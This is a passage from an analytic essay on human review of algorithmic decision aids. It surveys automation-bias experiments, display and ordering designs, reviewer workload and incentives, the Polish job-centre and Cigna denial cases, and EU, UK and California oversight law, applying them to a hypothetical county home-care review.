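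The pilots with the automatic version did consider other routes. In the San Antonio case, nine of them worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five sketchers and three pilots with the on-request version. Several in the automatic group drew a western route, found moderate turbulence near the end, rejected the route for that reason, and returned to the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A caseworker could make the same mistake by opening the nurse's letter, noticing that it covers only six weeks, and going back to the "stop" recommendation without asking how old the evidence for stopping is.

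Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketchers turned south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never opened the map that showed the wind. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 19 took the more efficient northern route. In the San Antonio case, one sketcher went all the way round the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. If the county shows its caseworkers only facts, they will similarly lose whatever the model can work out from the records better than they can.

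*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results from 27 flight dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. It concludes that a recommendation shown early in someone's own evaluation can affect how they understand the situation and which option they choose.

### Stating a condition or commanding an action

A display can describe a problem and leave the user to choose a response, or it can recommend one. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared these two kinds of display in a study of 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches. In most approaches, ice formed on the wings or the tail. The pilot had to work out which, because the two problems call for nearly opposite responses.

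Nine pilots had no aid. Another nine had a status display, which showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display, which told them how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the aircraft stalled, with the two displays combined:

| Information from the aid | Approaches with a stall |
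|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

At 70% reliability, these rates imply stalls on about 39% of approaches with the aid, which is worse than having no aid. The same arithmetic gives the reliability at which an aid starts to help. Let $e_0$ be the failure rate without the aid, $e_r$ the rate when the aid is right, and $e_w$ the rate when it is wrong. The aid reduces failures overall if its reliability $r$ satisfies

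$$r > \frac{e_w-e_0}{e_w-e_r}$$

The threshold is about 83% based on the pilots' results. This is a rough guide, because people may follow a more reliable aid more readily and so make more mistakes when it is wrong. The county could calculate its own threshold by having caseworkers decide closed files with a correct score, an incorrect score or no score.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information made pilots do worse than the unaided group with both status and command displays, and that the harm was particularly large with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the controls don't feel right for that diagnosis, which a pilot following an instruction has less reason to check. Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command may still be preferable when someone has to act at once,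 and that a status display is safer when there is time to think or when a wrong action would be very harmful.

A caseworker usually has time to think, so the county has good reason to prefer a status display. But the status has to be specific. Under the county's rule, "The claimant can wash, dress and cook alone" allows only one decision, so it works as a command to stop care. "Managed washing and dressing alone in August last year" reports a condition the caseworker can check and compare with later evidence.

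### When recommendations help and when they mislead

Medical screening provides the strongest evidence for showing people an AI's output. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every image. AI support did not increase false alarms, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common either, which suggests that radiologists were not missing dangerous ones. In another trial, with 685 colonoscopy patients, software marked possible growths on the live video. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

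The colonoscopy software is somewhat like a status display. It marks a place on the screen, and the doctor can immediately look there and decide what is there. A suggested category for a whole image is harder to check because the radiologist has to repeat the entire task.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when such a category is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

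| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better after a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The table doesn't show how many of those mammograms the same radiologists would have graded correctly without help, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the AI. According to Sánchez, the wider evidence that relying on AI can make doctors less accurate comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large the effect is.

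These results are compatible with the screening trials, which measured the average effect of a tool that was usually right. As in Skitka's flight simulator, an aid can help on average and still mislead people when it is wrong. Training may not prevent this, since Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Criticising the reviewer's answer

A critiquing system lets the reviewer answer first and comments only if it finds a problem. The reviewer still has to think about the case, and the system may catch a slip or a forgotten fact.

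Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system with medical laboratory technologists. The technologists had to identify the antibodies in a blood sample, information hospitals need before a transfusion. Across four cases, those with the system made fewer misdiagnoses than those without support, and the difference was extremely unlikely to be due to chance. The study was one of the few to evaluate critiquing, but because the comparison group had no support, it can't show whether a critique works better than a recommendation.

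If the software comments on a yes-or-no decision whenever the caseworker disagrees with the model, she will soon learn that a comment means the model would have chosen the other answer. The county can avoid this by having the software check her answer against the file and the rule. It could comment when she enters "can cook alone" but a recent letter contradicts this, or when her only evidence on washing is from before a hospital stay. Such a comment gives her a fact she can check, and it doesn't depend on the model being right about the claimant.

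Caseworkers can also be misled when the software makes no comment. Suppose they decide to stop care for 100 claimants and are wrong about 20 of them. The software comments on 12 of the 20 mistakes and on 8 of the 80 correct decisions. Of the 80 decisions it doesn't comment on, 8 are wrong, an error rate of 10% compared with 20% overall. But caseworkers who take silence as approval may stop checking their own work, and could then make 30 mistakes instead of 20. The screen should therefore show what the software checked, for example "No conflict found with letters since August. Telephone notes not checked."

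A critic can also find only the kinds of mistake its designers expected. Its designers would not have written a check for a daughter who is about to move away, for example, if no file had ever mentioned such a case. If most of its comments are trivial, caseworkers may learn to enter whatever answer avoids them.

### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed another approach, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* A conventional tool recommends one answer and explains it, which encourages people to judge the explanation instead of the case. With evaluative AI, the decision-maker chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the software supplies the evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any.

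One way to measure the evidence is to ask how much more likely a fact would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The logarithm of that ratio is the weight of evidence:

$$W(H:E)=\log_{10}\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ is the fact. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that half of all claimants due for review no longer need care, and that the model's 70% comes from two facts in the records. For the hypothesis that this claimant no longer needs care, the display might use these invented numbers:

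| Fact | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Billed hours fell from 14 to 8 a week | 7 to 4 | +0.243 |
| Managed washing and dressing alone in August last year | 4 to 3 | +0.125 |
| Left hospital last week | 1 to 6 | −0.778 |

The first two weights add up to 0.368, or odds of 7 to 3, which is the model's 70%. Adding the hospital stay gives −0.410, or odds of 7 to 18, which is the earlier 28%. The caseworker can see that the hospital stay outweighs the other two facts. She can also disregard a single row, such as the fall in billed hours once she knows about the daughter's cooking.

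This kind of display might have helped the pilots who rejected their own western route because of its turbulence and went back to the computer's route, which had no drawbacks listed beside it. Layton and colleagues similarly suggest that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them. They also warn that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The county could reduce that risk by including "fewer hours" and "ask the claimant first" among the options and letting the caseworker add her own.

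*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluative AI, which gives people weighted evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of a recommendation. People who received the evidence made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation. They were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. These results are encouraging, but they come from the team that developed the approach and don't show how a caseworker with forty files would use the evidence.

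The weights can be misleading, because adding them counts the same information twice if the billing records already reflect the hospital stay. A total at the bottom would also turn the table back into a recommendation, because people could read the total and skip the rows. Even without a total, a caseworker may count the rows on each side and conclude that the side with more facts is stronger. If the county can't estimate the weights from past claims, it is safer to list the facts without numbers.

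### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a review so that people have to think about the case before relying on the recommendation. The most common method is to make them record their own answer first.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced an ingredient to make the meal lower in carbohydrates. In one design, they chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. An office that chooses a design by staff preference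 might therefore reject the one that best helps reviewers avoid following wrong suggestions.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had less success. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer, and could change it after seeing the AI's. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers set its answers to be correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

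Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI every time. In the later blocks, their final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided first answers, whose accuracy did not decline significantly. The participants who judged first therefore gave up some of their own better answers.

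Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This does not prove that judging first does harm. Each block had only ten sounds and individual results varied widely, so a gap this large in the last block alone would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The study also tested whether the two groups changed differently across all four blocks, and the result was narrowly significant.

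Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Those who judged first also became less confident in their own initial answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent system led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

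The design limits what the experiment can show about real clinics. Over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 of the 48 were experienced doctors, although experience did not affect the results. Participants had little information about each patient beyond age group and sex. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order, so its effect can't be separated from tiredness or practice. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, and this mismatch may have confused people regardless of the AI's advice. A real system's reliability is unlikely to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases.

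The two experiments probably had different results partly because they compared judging first with different alternatives. In the meal study, the comparison group received the answer and an explanation together and could accept them without much thought. In the heart-sound study, people who saw the AI's answer first still had to listen to the recording before they could respond, so they may have thought about the case almost as much as those who judged first.

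People also had different grounds for disagreeing with the AI. Someone who thinks it has chosen the wrong ingredient can look at the plate and say why. Someone who hears a faint murmur can replay the recording, but may still have little more than an impression to weigh against a system with an advertised accuracy of 96%. Sánchez notes that doctors make diagnostic errors through lack of knowledge about as often as through biased thinking, and more deliberation doesn't supply missing knowledge. If this explains the difference, judging first should work better for a caseworker who has the nurse's letter than for one who has only the old records. No experiment has yet tested this by varying both the order and the available facts.

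### Other experiments on order

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested when to show a computer's suggestions to 18 military planners, who had to work out what an enemy force might do. In some scenarios the planners saw the computer's list of possible enemy plans first, and in others they made their own list before seeing it. The tool improved the work of planners with moderate experience but made no significant difference to experts. In one scenario, the computer's list left out an important group of enemy plans. By one count in the paper, five planners left out the same group, and four of them had made their own list first.

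About two-thirds of the planners judged first, so the comparison is between four out of roughly 12 and one out of roughly six. These groups are too small for the difference to count as evidence against judging first. The result does show that people can do their own work first and still copy a computer's mistake.

Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This would help when the model has missed the nurse's letter but do harm when the caseworker has missed something in the records.

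Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference was not significant, and both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. In both orders, the AI also wrote a comparison of the two opinions that pointed out where they disagreed. The AI alone scored 90%, so it gave few wrong answers that could mislead clinicians who saw them first. The trial therefore suggests that order matters little when the AI is usually right, but it gives less evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

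### An order for the home-care review

The evidence doesn't support relying on order alone to catch a bad recommendation. Still, it is reasonable for the county to ask for the caseworker's answer before showing her the score, because she often has facts the model lacks and her answer leaves a record of her initial judgement. Answering first may also help her keep the skill of judging claims herself.

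The caseworker could start with the facts and answer the rule's three questions, naming the entry that supports each answer. For cooking, she would enter "no" and select the nurse's letter. The software would check her answers for conflicts with the file before showing the score, which would appear beside her answers and the notice about what the score leaves out. In the heart-sound study, people could replay the recording after seeing the AI's answer, but their first answer was only "normal" or "abnormal" with a confidence rating and no reason. A caseworker who can see the nurse's sentence next to the 70% has a reason to keep her answer, as well as a record of it.

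If a caseworker changes her mind after seeing the score, the software should ask why. She might answer that the score made her look at the billing records again, or only that the score was high. The software should accept either answer, because the score can reflect something she doesn't know. But if caseworkers often give the second answer, the county will know they are deferring to the score without learning anything about the claimant.

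The software doesn't have to show the score every time. When a recent first-hand observation already settles one of the rule's questions, as the nurse's letter does for cooking, the score can only confirm the decision or sway the caseworker against it. The county could hide the score in those cases. The radiology experiment suggested that some cases may be better left to the person alone.

This order adds an hour to her day if she reviews 20 claims and takes three minutes to write down her answers for each. The county could save some of that time by asking for a full first answer only before care is reduced or stopped, since mistakes in those cases do the most harm.

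### The effect of the AI label

A reviewer's opinion of a recommendation also depends partly on where they think it came from. Goulas and colleagues found in a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper that graders judged identical advice differently when it was labelled as coming from AI.

People's opinion of a source doesn't necessarily change whether they follow its advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it had the AI label, but wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. A caseworker who says she distrusts the model may still follow it, so the county can't treat her stated distrust as evidence that she is checking its output.

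Removing the label would not solve this, because the caseworker might then assume that a colleague had taken the nurse's letter into account. The label should help her judge what the advice is worth, and "AI recommendation" hardly does. A better label would be "Calculated from billing and assessment records up to 30 September; no one has reviewed this claim". She could see from it that the advice came from software and could not reflect a letter written on 5 October.

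## Giving the reviewer time, authority and a duty to decide

In the review described so far, the caseworker reads the facts, answers the rule's three questions, compares her answers with the score, and sometimes phones the claimant. Whether she does any of this depends on how many claims she has that day and on what happens to her when she disagrees with the model.

Suppose a proper check of one claim takes twelve minutes, and the county gives each caseworker 60 claims in a seven-hour day. That leaves her an average of seven minutes per claim, so she can't be checking every claim properly, whatever the county's written procedure requires.

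She could check some files fully and skim the others. If she has $T$ minutes for $N$ claims, a full check takes $c$ minutes and a skim takes $q$, the largest number of full checks is

$$n=\frac{T-qN}{c-q}$$

With three-minute skims, the reviewer has time for 26 full checks (240 divided by 9). The other 34 claimants get a decision that rests on little more than the recommendation. If she skims the files with the highest scores, she may miss a decisive letter in one of them.

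The county would do better to start from the time a claim needs. It could allow three minutes on top of the twelve for writing down a first answer, and an average of four more if one claim in five needs a twenty-minute phone call. At 19 minutes per claim, a caseworker can decide 22 claims a day, so the county needs three caseworkers for the work it had given to one. This still leaves no time for breaks or unusually long files.

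People who have too little time may still try to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the AI had probably awarded wrongly, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would be a poor way to choose home-care files. The study examined participants' experience of the work, so it can't show which approach catches the most errors.

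### When disagreeing takes more effort

In many review systems, reviewers can agree with one click but need several steps to disagree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this difference in a preregistered experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had supplied. Participants had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

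Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this advantage disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

Extra effort therefore did not make these reviewers less accurate, but it changed which errors they made. That could matter a great deal to the county. Suppose the model recommends stopping care for 100 people and is wrong about 30 of them (these numbers are invented):

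| | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overridden | Correct decisions | People who wrongly lose care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing is easy | 20 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Disagreeing takes effort | 14 | 4 | 80 | 16 |

Accuracy is the same in both rows, but six more people who can't wash, dress or cook alone lose their care.

Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no difference. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so a larger one might have worked. But some errors may have been too hard for these participants, since people don't learn the reporting rules by being more motivated. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke the rules.

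The researchers propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. In the county, a caseworker could mark a recommendation as wrong and pass the paperwork to a colleague. The paperwork would take just as long, but it would no longer give her a reason to agree with the recommendation.

### Three rules for giving reasons

Justifying a decision also takes effort. Beck and colleagues mention this as a comparable burden, though they did not test it. If the county asks for reasons only when a caseworker overrides the model, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

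Suppose a caseworker values a correct decision at one point, and writing a justification costs her the equivalent of $k$ points. She thinks there is a probability $p$ that the recommendation is wrong. Overriding is worth $p-k$ to her and agreeing is worth $1-p$, so she overrides only if

$$p>\frac{1+k}{2}$$

If there is no paperwork, she overrides whenever she thinks the model is more likely wrong than right. If $k$ is 0.4, she has to be more than 70% sure that the model is wrong. Given the discharge letter, the chance that the claimant still needs care is 72%, which would be just enough. With slightly weaker evidence, she would sign a decision that she believed was probably wrong.

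If she has to give reasons for every decision, $k$ applies to both choices and cancels out. It also cancels out if the software asks for reasons on a random sample, provided that it picks the sample after she has recorded her decision and ignores whether she agreed. The three rules take very different amounts of time. This comparison assumes 60 claims a day, six overrides and five minutes per justification:

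| When the caseworker must give reasons | Time per day | Effect on her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only for overrides | 30 minutes | Favours agreeing |
| For every decision | 5 hours | Favours neither, but leaves two minutes to review each claim |
| For a random one in ten | 30 minutes | Favours neither |

So a random sample takes no more of reviewers' time than the one-sided rule and does not discourage disagreement. But the county collects about three explanations of overrides a week instead of 30, and these explanations are useful for finding faults in the model. Choosing from a short menu of reasons after every decision would recover some of that information and take little time. Asking for full reasons every time is practical only when caseloads are small, and staff under pressure will probably start pasting in standard text.

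The county might also require a caseworker to give reasons whenever she stops or reduces care, whether or not the model recommended it, because anyone who loses care should get an explanation. This would make stopping care more work than continuing it. The county may be happy with that, since wrongly stopping care does more harm than wrongly continuing it.

Reviewers sometimes disagree with an AI output even when doing so takes extra effort. Allegheny County's call screeners often rejected mistaken "mandatory" labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, apparently because they had good evidence and supervisors who would listen to it.

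### Who answers for an error

If an office investigates mistakes only when a caseworker overrode the model, its staff learn to agree with the model. A wrong override is visibly the caseworker's own mistake, but if she wrongly agrees, she can point to the score.

Holding people responsible for mistakes of both kinds may help. In a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time,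 but there was no such difference among students who were accountable for their performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The results may differ between the studies because students have nothing at stake until a researcher gives them a reason to care, while pilots already expect to answer for what they do. Experienced caseworkers may be more like the pilots.

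Being watched can also make people reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants had reason to care how others would see them, even though their image did not affect their pay. They followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than other participants, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time but replaced some of its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. A caseworker who thinks her manager sees agreeing with the AI as lazy might do the same. Managers should therefore ask caseworkers which facts they used, and treat neither agreement nor disagreement as a good sign.

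Blame also depends on what the reviewer could realistically have done. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article, argues that people are plausibly negligent if they follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. A nurse's letter is readily accessible if it is one click away, but much less so if it is on page 31 of a scan in another system and the reviewer has seven minutes. In the second case, whoever set the workload is partly responsible if the reviewer misses the letter.

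### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system for unemployed people and required all its job centres to use it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of information to assign each person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% of people were in the third profile, which was meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, but in practice local job centres offered them little.

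The government originally meant the score as advice, and the software let clerks accept or refuse it. Early statistics suggest that clerks changed just under one result in 100. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

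A low override rate doesn't prove that review is failing, because the recommendations may usually be right. But it limits how many errors review can correct. If the profile was wrong for one person in ten, clerks who changed one result in 100 could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors.

The clerks could, however, influence the score during the interview, when they had to match each person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that using the tool required many discretionary judgements of this kind, which no legal rules governed. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff in some offices might adjust a decision to suit what the unemployed person expected. Some clerks may have found it easier to influence the score than to override it. That could help a person with a sympathetic clerk, but it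 would leave no record of disagreement for anyone to examine.

The government had reasons to want less discretion. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* notes that the previous system favoured people with better skills, and that critics had found it opaque and uneven between regions. The ministry wanted more uniform decisions but also wanted clerks to have the final say. Clerks who fear their supervisors will probably resolve that conflict by accepting the score.

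### Denials at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna handled some of these reviews. An algorithm checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. The system, called PXDX, was a set of matching rules more than ten years old and far simpler than a modern AI model.

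Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one described doing 50 in ten seconds.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. If she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had about ten seconds for each. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. ProPublica describes no similar measure of how many denials were correct.

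Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. The company declined to give further details. Its account is hard to reconcile with that of Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

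Appeals were unlikely to reveal many mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. His own doctor had ordered the test for persistent bone pain, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

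### Permission to ask and to wait

A reviewer needs some way to act when the file doesn't contain the answer. On the home-care screen, "nobody has asked" appears beside "help from family". If the caseworker can only choose between stopping and continuing care, she has to guess. She needs a third choice that postpones the decision while she calls the claimant or the hospital.

The county also has to decide whether care continues while she waits for an answer. Postponing the decision is meant to protect the claimant, but it does harm if care stops. If care continues, the county may pay for a few unnecessary weeks. It can limit that cost by setting a deadline after which a colleague looks at the claim.

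Targets can make the option to postpone a claim useless. A caseworker whose manager counts only finished claims loses time on every phone call and gets no credit for a claim she postpones. The county could count a justified postponement as completed work, or measure the hours she spends on review instead of the number of claims she closes. It would then have to watch for caseworkers who repeatedly postpone difficult decisions.

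Phone calls take a lot of staff time, so the county should check what they achieve. If each call lasts twenty minutes and one in ten changes a decision, each changed decision takes 200 minutes of staff time. That is probably worthwhile if the change prevents someone from losing care she needs, but not if it corrects a small error in her billed hours.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, with safeguards, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The EU's data protection authorities explain in their guidelines that the article still applies if human involvement is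 only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

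The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the case involved two separate companies. Still, its reasoning makes it risky for any organisation to assume that a score becomes a human decision once a person signs it off. A Tech Policy Press commentary cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

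Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

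These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, including decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European equivalent of the home-care model would fall under the December 2027 date.

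The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow more automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which a home-care model would probably use. The government can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

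California's SB 1120 is more specific about the facts a reviewer must consider. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that treatment is not medically necessary, and an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual clinical circumstances. Software used in the process must also consider individual circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. A doctor who signs a batch of unopened files would struggle to meet this standard. Another California measure, SB 947, concerns dismissal and discipline at work from July 2027.

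None of the health and data protection rules described here sets a minimum number of minutes per case. An organisation can write a compliant procedure, appoint qualified reviewers and still give them 60 claims a day. The federal disclosure rules for clinical software have the same gap, because they cover what clinicians can review, while the hospital decides the clinicians' working conditions.

### Green's objection to review duties

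Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubts that such duties protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who reviews the output. The agency and the developer also escape responsibility, because the reviewer appears to have made the decision.

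Green would require an agency to provide evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. In the home-care case, the county would have to test its caseworkers with the model before using it on real claims.

The Polish case supports part of his argument. Clerks could refuse any result, but this did little to correct the system. Pressure came from outside the review process, when the state audit office found that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

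Others would keep the duty of review and define it more precisely. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues summarise, propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold. An inspector could check each of them at the county:

| Condition | What it could mean for the caseworker | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: she has the means to intervene | She can continue care or postpone the decision herself | Whether her changes took effect |
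| Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a problem | She sees the nurse's letter and what the score leaves out | The screen she used and the records she could open |
| Self-control: she is in charge of her own actions, for example not exhausted | She has about 22 claims a day | Work schedules and time logs |
| Fitting intentions: she is motivated to do the job properly | Her targets don't reward quick agreement | Scorecards and rules on promotion |

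The Cigna case bears on both positions. Many states already required doctors to review claims properly, and California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". As Green would expect, these rules did not prevent decisions that took 1.2 seconds. But the company's spreadsheets recorded how many cases each doctor handled, so a regulator with a duty to inspect them could have seen the problem without judging any medical questions. This is a good argument for defining the reviewer's duty in measurable terms.

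The two approaches are partly compatible, because nobody can test a form of oversight until someone has specified it. They differ when the county gives its caseworkers enough time, authority and information, and the caseworkers still fail to catch the model's errors. A law that required only those three things would treat the county as compliant, but under Green's proposal the county could not justify using the model with that form of review.

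## Checking that review improves decisions and that skill lasts

To meet Green's standard, the county would have to show that its review works. For the same kind of claim, it needs to measure how often the model is right without review, how often caseworkers are right without the model, and how often they are right with it. If the county compares only caseworkers with and without the model, it may find that the model helps them but miss that the model would have done better alone.

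Caseworkers can't estimate these figures from their own experience. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge how the model performed overall.

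### Why the override rate says little

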